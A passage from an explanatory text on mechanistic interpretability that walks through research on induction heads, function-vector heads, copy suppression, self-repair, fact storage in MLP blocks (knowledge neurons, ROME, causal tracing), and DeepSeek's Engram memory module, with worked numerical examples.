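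Take the text "kettle lamp river kettle", and suppose that a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kettle | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | lamp | kettle | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | river | lamp | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 (current) | kettle | river | 0 | 0.7% |

If full attention to a token adds 4 to its logit, "lamp" gains about 3.9, and the other two words gain less than 0.1 each. The first "kettle" gets no extra attention, even though it is the same word as the current one, because the head attends to tokens whose predecessor matches the current word. An ordinary one-layer model has no induction heads because it has no earlier layer in which to record the predecessors.

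The algorithm doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. The algorithm should also make mistakes when a repeated word is followed by something new. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the word "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a model became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" when induction heads formed during training, because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

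### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. A model this simple allows researchers to multiply its weight matrices together and see how attending to one token changes the logit of every other. For a single head, the product is

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E,$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect one by one.

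Elhage and colleagues therefore summarised each matrix by its *eigenvalues*. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens $v$ raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both $M$ and the matrix that compares the current token with the recorded predecessors. The weights therefore contain both operations the algorithm needs.

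Positive eigenvalues show that a head copies on average, but a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues also later fixed a software bug that had affected their diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a second head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account is the minimal version of the mechanism, and real heads can match on more than one preceding token.

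*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how induction heads form. In a modified transformer trained on a minimal copying task, changes along three dimensions of the weights accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the length of the text.

Olsson and colleagues could not repeat the weight analysis in models with MLP blocks, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. More than one mechanism fits this definition. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "kettle" and passes on its *position*, and the induction head then attends one place further along. This version also predicts "lamp",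 but it does not need a record of each token's predecessor, as the first version does.

### Evidence from ablation and from training

Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use the text it has already read to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, so a loss lower by 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.

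To test the hypothesis, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP blocks, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause, since heads and MLP blocks can work together. They did no ablations on their largest models.

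For the large models, the main evidence was timing. Early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models had neither the jump nor the heads.

This is a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues suggest another explanation for it. The models might have been learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous.

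"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested for causation by changing the architecture so that attention could match each position partly by the token before it, which a one-layer model normally can't do. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment is good evidence that access to the preceding token produces the sudden improvement in in-context learning in small models. It is much weaker evidence about large models, which have many other ways to combine their layers.

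### Looser kinds of matching

Some induction heads do more than repeat text, which is one reason to think that induction heads might do so much. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied random tokens and also helped with translation. When the model read a sentence in English and then in French, the head attended to the English word whose translation came next. Another head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit.

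Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads run the same algorithm on more abstract information, so that A only has to be similar to an earlier token. The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to where the heads attend and which logits they raise. It lacks the weight analysis that supports the account of literal copying.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match loosely in another way, by combining evidence from long and short matches. After "the old kettle", for example, the circuit can give most weight to what followed the whole phrase earlier in the text and some to what followed "kettle" alone. The balance depends on the size of the scores. If a match in the "kettle lamp river kettle" example scored 1 instead of 5, "lamp" would get only 48% of the attention and the rest would be spread over the other positions.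 Trained models use this softer matching.

Some heads only partly behave like induction heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports heads with induction scores between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls them "content movers". They respond to earlier patterns but do not copy them reliably. Being an induction head is therefore a matter of degree, and a study's list of induction heads depends on its threshold.

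### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model should answer "late". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "late" doesn't occur in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. They identified function-vector heads with a form of activation patching. First they averaged a head's output over many normal prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer. If that probability rises from 5% to 25%, the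 score on that prompt is 0.20.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. At first, removing either kind of head lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. This agrees with earlier ablation studies, such as one by Crosbie and Shutova that *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites as evidence that induction heads are important.

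But the two kinds of head are related. Few heads were in the top 2% for both scores, yet a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. A list of induction heads therefore tends to include some that also carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The heads removed in the earlier ablations therefore mattered mostly for a reason other than induction.

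The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the improvement between the 50th and the 500th token. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The 2022 and 2025 results are largely compatible because they concern two different abilities with the same name.

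The account of induction heads still describes a computation more completely than the account of function-vector heads does. A function-vector score shows that a head's output can restore performance on a task, but not how the head gets from "hot → cold" and "tall → short" to a vector for "opposites".

Heads can also change roles. Yin and Steinhardt studied the Pythia models, which have published snapshots from throughout training. They found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they have not tested what happens if a model can't form induction heads.

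Work in 2026 complicates the division of labour further:

- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing function-vector heads did more harm to predictions early in a text, while the harm from removing induction heads grew with the length of the text. Models that gained layers during training, or that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did.
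- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with very high induction scores in all eight of the small models it examined. Ablating the single strongest one clearly reduced copying in three models, compared with ablating random heads, but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did as much damage or more.

The weak effects in GPT-2 are consistent with the description of the heads, since a model usually has several induction heads and the others may be enough. An MLP block is also much larger than a head. But these results are evidence against the claim that induction heads alone produce in-context learning. The description of the mechanism has held up better than the hypothesis about its importance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the two-head circuit as the explanation for small models, and says that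 larger models use a more complex version of the same principle.

### Copy suppression

GPT-2 small also contains a head that works against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer (the numbering starts at 0). They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
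2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit, which makes other continuations such as "war" more likely.

This head compares the predicted token with earlier tokens, whereas an induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier token.

Previous studies had noticed the head in narrower settings, where it seemed to make the model's predictions worse. In the task that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Several *name mover* heads copy "Mary" into the prediction, while head 10.7 makes "Mary" less likely, so researchers called it a "negative name mover". In tests with repeated random tokens, it looked like an "anti-induction head". Copy suppression explains both results, because in both tasks the token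 that the model is about to repeat is the right answer. The two older labels described the head's effect in particular tasks, much as "Duel gate" did for half of an adder.

McDougall and colleagues first checked the weights by calculating, for every token in the vocabulary, what would happen if the head attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. Many of the exceptions were common words such as "of" and "that". They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was that same token.

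They then looked at ordinary web text. Among a sample of the predictions that the head improved the most, 80% fitted the three steps.

### How much of the head the description explains

A description can fit the weights and still miss much of what a head does in practice. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it draw only on the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and they let it change each of those tokens' logits only downwards. They then compared this stripped-down head with a full mean ablation of its direct effect on the output:

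$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}.$$

Each $D$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. If ablating the head gave an average divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The published figure is 76.9%.

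Such a figure matters because most studies of components use a single task. The name-mover task could show that head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name, but not whether the head does anything else on other text. A share measured across ordinary text shows how much of the head's behavior is still unexplained and gives later researchers a number to improve on.

The number depends a good deal on how it is calculated, as McDougall and colleagues show in their appendices:

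| What the test measures or allows | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Divergence between predictions (main result) | 76.9% |
| Average effect on the loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, whether up or down | 45% |
| Divergence, with attention recalculated only from the predicted tokens | 25% |
| The same, after allowing for related words and fitting two numbers per token | 61% |

The fourth and fifth tests are stricter because the main test keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter, even if information other than the model's prediction helped set them. McDougall and colleagues conclude from these tests that the head has other important functions. Some failures may still be copy suppression, since most of the worst cases involved capitalised words, which the stricter tests often failed to match.

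The main figure, 76.9%, also needs a baseline. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kinds of restriction to other heads in the last three layers, they often recovered more than 50% of the effect, even for heads that don't suppress copying. Head 10.7 still had the highest share, so the description fits it best. But part of the 76.9% reflects how easy the test is, so head 10.7's lead over the other heads is better evidence for the description than the 76.9% itself.

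McDougall and colleagues explain what the head does but don't settle why training produced it. One possibility is that it makes the model less overconfident. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another possibility is that early layers learn to copy too readily and later layers learn to correct them.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a sequence of this second kind in the Pythia models. On the same task with Mary and John, models early in training preferred "John", the name that occurs twice. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell to 31.7% accuracy in choosing between the two names, below the 50% expected from guessing. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active at this stage, but the head that later suppresses that name was barely attending to it. Transplanting that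 head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on the model's size. This is a different head in a different family of models, so the result supports the general idea more than it explains head 10.7.

In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues (2025) studied heads that seemed to favour true facts over false statements in the prompt. Strengthening these heads could also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they suppress copied words in general rather than detecting falsehoods. Their behaviour also varied with the subject matter, especially in larger models.

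### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablations can underestimate a component's effect. Suppose an early head copies "love" into the prediction, adding 5 to its logit, and a later head responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of +3. If an experimenter ablates the early head, the later head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 3 even though the early head was contributing 5.

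Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*, or the *hydra effect*, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer often caused another to compensate in part. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which could have explained the effect because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so favors backups.

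Self-repair has several causes. In the name-mover task, McDougall and colleagues ablated three name movers and attributed 39% of the compensation to head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer. Other heads acted as true backups. They normally attend little to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are ablated, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on the full range of training text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. They traced part of it to small sets of neurons and part to *layer normalisation*, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a large contribution makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. This effect doesn't require a component dedicated to replacing the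 missing head.

The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. No fixed correction can therefore convert the damage from an ablation into the head's normal contribution. In the example with "love", an experimenter can instead measure both the 5 that the head itself adds to the logit in the intact model and the fall of 3 that remains when the head is removed and the rest of the model compensates.

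## "Memory centres" and the storage of facts

Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will usually answer "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so no attention head can copy it, and the model has to produce it from its weights. Many researchers think the MLP blocks store such facts, so one might call these blocks the model's memory centre. For this analogy, there is also a formula for what the blocks compute.

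### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the weights that an MLP neuron applies to its input a *key*, and the fixed vector that it contributes a *value*. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well $x$ matches the key, and $f$ sets negative products to 0.

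Suppose a block has only two neurons, and describe each value by what it adds to the logits of three words:

| | Key | "Boeing" | "Seattle" | "tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, −1) | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | +2 | +3 |

If the vector for "Space Needle" is (2, 1), neuron 1 has a match of 2 − 1 = 1 and neuron 2 has a match of 0 + 1 = 1. The block adds 3 to "Boeing", 4 to "Seattle" and 3 to "tower". "Seattle" gets the largest increase, even though each neuron alone adds more to another word. If the vector for "lighthouse" is (1, 2), neuron 1 has a match of −1, which becomes 0, and neuron 2 has a match of 2. The block then adds 4 to "Seattle" and 6 to "tower".

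This is a functional claim, since it gives the output for any input. But the formula holds for every MLP block, including one with random weights. Whether a block is a memory of anything in particular depends on what its keys match and whether its values are suitable responses to those matches.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that best matched its key. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

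The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues checked whether each value's top-ranked word was the word that followed the neuron's best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still did not match. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not top-ranked for any single neuron, as with "Seattle" in the example. So a block can contribute to the right answer even when no single neuron represents it.

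### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express particular facts. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by raising its activation from 0 to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

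$$\text{score} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

About four neurons per fact scored highly across many wordings of that fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons", and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Zeroing neurons that Dai and colleagues chose simply for being highly active lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

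The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the method selects neurons whose ablation lowers the probability of the answer. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron. Zeroing the selected neurons together would therefore be expected to lower the probability too.

Other results in the study depend less on how the neurons were selected. On text from the web, the neurons were much more active when a passage mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for example, than when it mentioned only Ireland. Dai and colleagues also erased the values of 20 neurons associated with places of birth. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 107% on places of birth and by 1% on other kinds of fact, which is good evidence that the neurons are selective. But when they tried to replace one fact with another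 by rewriting the neurons' values, the new answer became the model's top answer in only 34% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves all its activations.
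2. The model reads the same prompt, but with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so it usually gets the answer wrong.
3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

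Meng and colleagues then restored activations in the lower layers while holding the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The restored activations lost most of their effect, so most of that effect had depended on the MLP blocks in the middle layers.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a subject and output facts about it, that these outputs add up over several layers, and that attention later copies the total to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing supports part of this functional claim by showing that activations in those blocks carry information the model needs, but it doesn't show that the fact came from the weights there.

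### Rewriting a fact

To test the claim about weights, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). It treats the whole pattern of neuron activations in one MLP block as the key, where Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own. If the subject produces activations $a$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into the block's output, ROME replaces $W$ with

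$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wa)\,(C^{-1}a)^\top}{a^\top C^{-1} a}.$$

The new output for the subject is then exactly $v_*$, a vector the experimenter found by searching for one that makes the model give the new answer. The matrix $C$ records which activations are common in ordinary text and is used to steer the change away from them.

In the two-neuron example, both neurons have an activation of 1 for "Space Needle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, an experimenter could make each neuron add 4 to "Paris", for a total of 8. But "lighthouse" activates neuron 2 with a strength of 2, so it would also add 8 to "Paris", which would then outscore "tower". If ordinary text often activates neuron 2 and seldom activates neuron 1, ROME avoids this by putting nearly all the change into neuron 1, which hardly affects "lighthouse".

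Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did so when they rephrased the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL the results were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased prompt | Similar subjects still right |
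|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not say that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in medicine. Edits also worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the average causal trace was strongest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

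### Does tracing predict where to edit?

The results of tracing and editing had been shown to match on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether they also matched for individual facts. If a fact is stored at the layer that causal tracing identifies, editing that layer should work better than editing another.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, stronger traces were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation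 of −0.13).

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain among the other layers. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and including the tracing results never raised the share explained by more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came in an artificial task in which the model had to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, as in causal tracing.

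An edit can succeed in the wrong place because the residual stream is a sum. If layers 16 to 20 normally add 4 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" will outweigh them without changing the weights that produce "Seattle".

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, generalize the problem. They develop a method for finding the best possible edit at any given location, and describe a case in which edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

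Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. They suggest that it addresses where the network carries information, which is a different question from where an edit can best change it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits at many of those layers should work, which makes the results of Hase and colleagues less damaging to the claim that middle MLP blocks can store facts. But it also means that one can't tell from ROME's success which block stored the original fact.

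### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected to the word "knowledge" in "knowledge neurons". They ran the search for these neurons on grammar instead of facts, and it worked just as well. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those".

Zeroing the second neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plurals but can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. Zeroing these neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

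Niu and colleagues then gave ROME harder tests. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to the dentist. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge.

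The failure with Ottawa is a strong objection to the word but only a weak one to the formula, because a key-value memory works in one direction, much as a phone book lets you look up a number by name but not a name by number. Changing the entry for "Canada" should not change the entry for "Ottawa", and Meng and colleagues had already reported that each direction needs its own edit. The failure with "tooth pain" is more informative because it suggests that the key depends on the wording, and that the network has no single entry for the ailment that both phrases retrieve.

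Niu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to grammar and found no clear division between an early MLP stage and a late attention stage. The division was also unclear for many individual facts. The three-step account may therefore describe the average fact better than it describes any particular fact.

### Later work on recall

Two papers support the key-value account with evidence other than editing. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts without training. The MLP's size grows with the number of facts at the slowest rate that information theory allows, and the MLP can recall facts inside a transformer. This proves that MLP blocks can store and recall facts, but not that trained models do it the same way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the keys and values with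 the features produced by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into features, and finds the keys and values almost as easy to interpret.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the standard account, in which an MLP first combines the features of a name, so that "Jordan" represents a particular person, and then retrieves associated facts such as "plays basketball". The paper acknowledges the concern that networks represent far more features than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in many. This is a serious problem for the idea of a "Dublin neuron", but less of one for ROME's version of the memory, where the key is a pattern across the whole block.

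Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested whether recall happens in one place. They gave two newer models 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the vectors for the name after a given layer and looked for the earliest layer at which the model could still answer "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

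Next they looked for the layers that mattered before that point. They passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers, and used activations from a prompt about Bill Gates at every layer in between. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

Most facts needed several layers. The routes averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vectors. In Llama, 33% of the routes skipped at least one layer, and in Qwen 79% did. In about 80% of cases a second route also worked, usually a longer one through deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading".

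Their evidence counts heavily against the idea that a fact sits in one layer, but less against Meng and colleagues' claim that the output builds up over several middle layers. A layer on the route may be necessary because it retrieves the fact, prepares the name for a later layer to look up, or puts a retrieved fact into a usable form. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these roles, and each tested layer contained attention heads as well as an MLP block. Hochman and colleagues add that the second routes may play no part in normal operation.

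The multi-step account of recall could explain the results of Hase and colleagues. An edit could succeed by changing any step that recall depends on, whether or not that step supplies the fact.

Research on editing has moved to smaller targets. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that methods based on causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and proposes editing selected individual neurons instead. This improves the edits but somewhat reduces fluency. Locating neurons may therefore still help with editing, but given Wang and Veitch's work, a better edit is weak evidence that the chosen neurons held the fact.

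### A memory built on purpose

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach and added a memory to a model's design. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) named the module Engram, after the neuroscientific term for the physical trace of a memory. One of its designers, Damai Dai, was also the first author of the work on knowledge neurons.

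Engram takes the last two or three tokens of the text, such as "Princess of Wales", and a fixed rule converts them into row numbers in large tables. Each row holds a vector that the model learned in training. The module joins the retrieved vectors into one, $e$, and a gate decides how much of it to use:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e.$$

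Here $h$ is the token's current vector, with $d$ entries, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the module adds almost nothing. The original version then mixes neighbouring tokens in a small further step. The text alone determines which rows the model will read, so nobody has to use ablations to find this memory.

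The Engram module is now in use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total, whose stated purpose is "to decouple memorization from computation". *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies versions of Engram in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

A stated purpose doesn't settle what a part does once training has shaped the rest of the network around it. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues trained two models of 27 billion parameters on the same text, with the same amount of computation per token. Both were *mixture-of-experts* models, which replace an MLP block with many smaller ones and run only a few of them for each token. The Engram model had fewer of these experts and spent the 5.7 billion parameters saved on lookup tables. Some of the scores were:

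| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 58.0 | 62.7 | +4.7 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

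(The abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4, which is the gain that the full results show for a revised version of the test.)

Although Engram is a memory, it raised scores least on the two plainest tests of recall, and a test of reasoning improved more than either. Cheng and colleagues say the gains were larger in reasoning than in knowledge, but the results on Chinese exam questions show that this depends on which tests one compares.

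They also switched Engram off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text, stayed at 81% to 93%. They conclude that Engram is the model's "primary repository" of factual knowledge.

The comparison model makes this conclusion harder to interpret. It never had Engram, yet it scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, nearly as high as the model with Engram on, so the task doesn't require such a module. The model trained with Engram came to depend on its tables and would score about 15 with Engram off. That drop may also reflect disruption to later layers, which had never run without Engram's output. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, so they concentrate on factual recall and reading comprehension and give no reasoning scores for the model with Engram off.

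Cheng and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to Engram reducing the work of the early layers. An ordinary model can need about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens, first representing "Wales" the country and then "Princess of Wales" the title. If a lookup supplies the phrase at once, the remaining layers are free for other things. In support, they found that the activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model. This fits the explanation, but similar activations could have other causes. A more direct test would be to train an Engram model with several layers fewer and see whether it still reasons as well as the full-depth model without Engram.

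## "Language networks" and "reasoning networks" in language models

The studies of factual recall looked for the parts of a network that supply a single fact. Other researchers look for the parts behind a whole ability, such as language or reasoning, using a method and vocabulary borrowed from brain imaging.

### The localizer

Several regions of the human brain, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond strongly to language but much less to music, arithmetic or computer code. Neuroscientists call these regions the *language network*. They find it with a *localizer*, which is a contrast between two sets of stimuli. A volunteer in a brain scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to the sentences make up the language network. Reading either one activates the visual system, so the contrast leaves it out.

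Other localizers identify two networks for thinking. The *multiple demand network* is more active during hard problems than easy ones, whether they are spatial, verbal or mathematical. The *theory of mind network* is active when people think about what others believe. Its localizer compares stories about a person with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph or map, which also misrepresents the world but isn't in anyone's mind.

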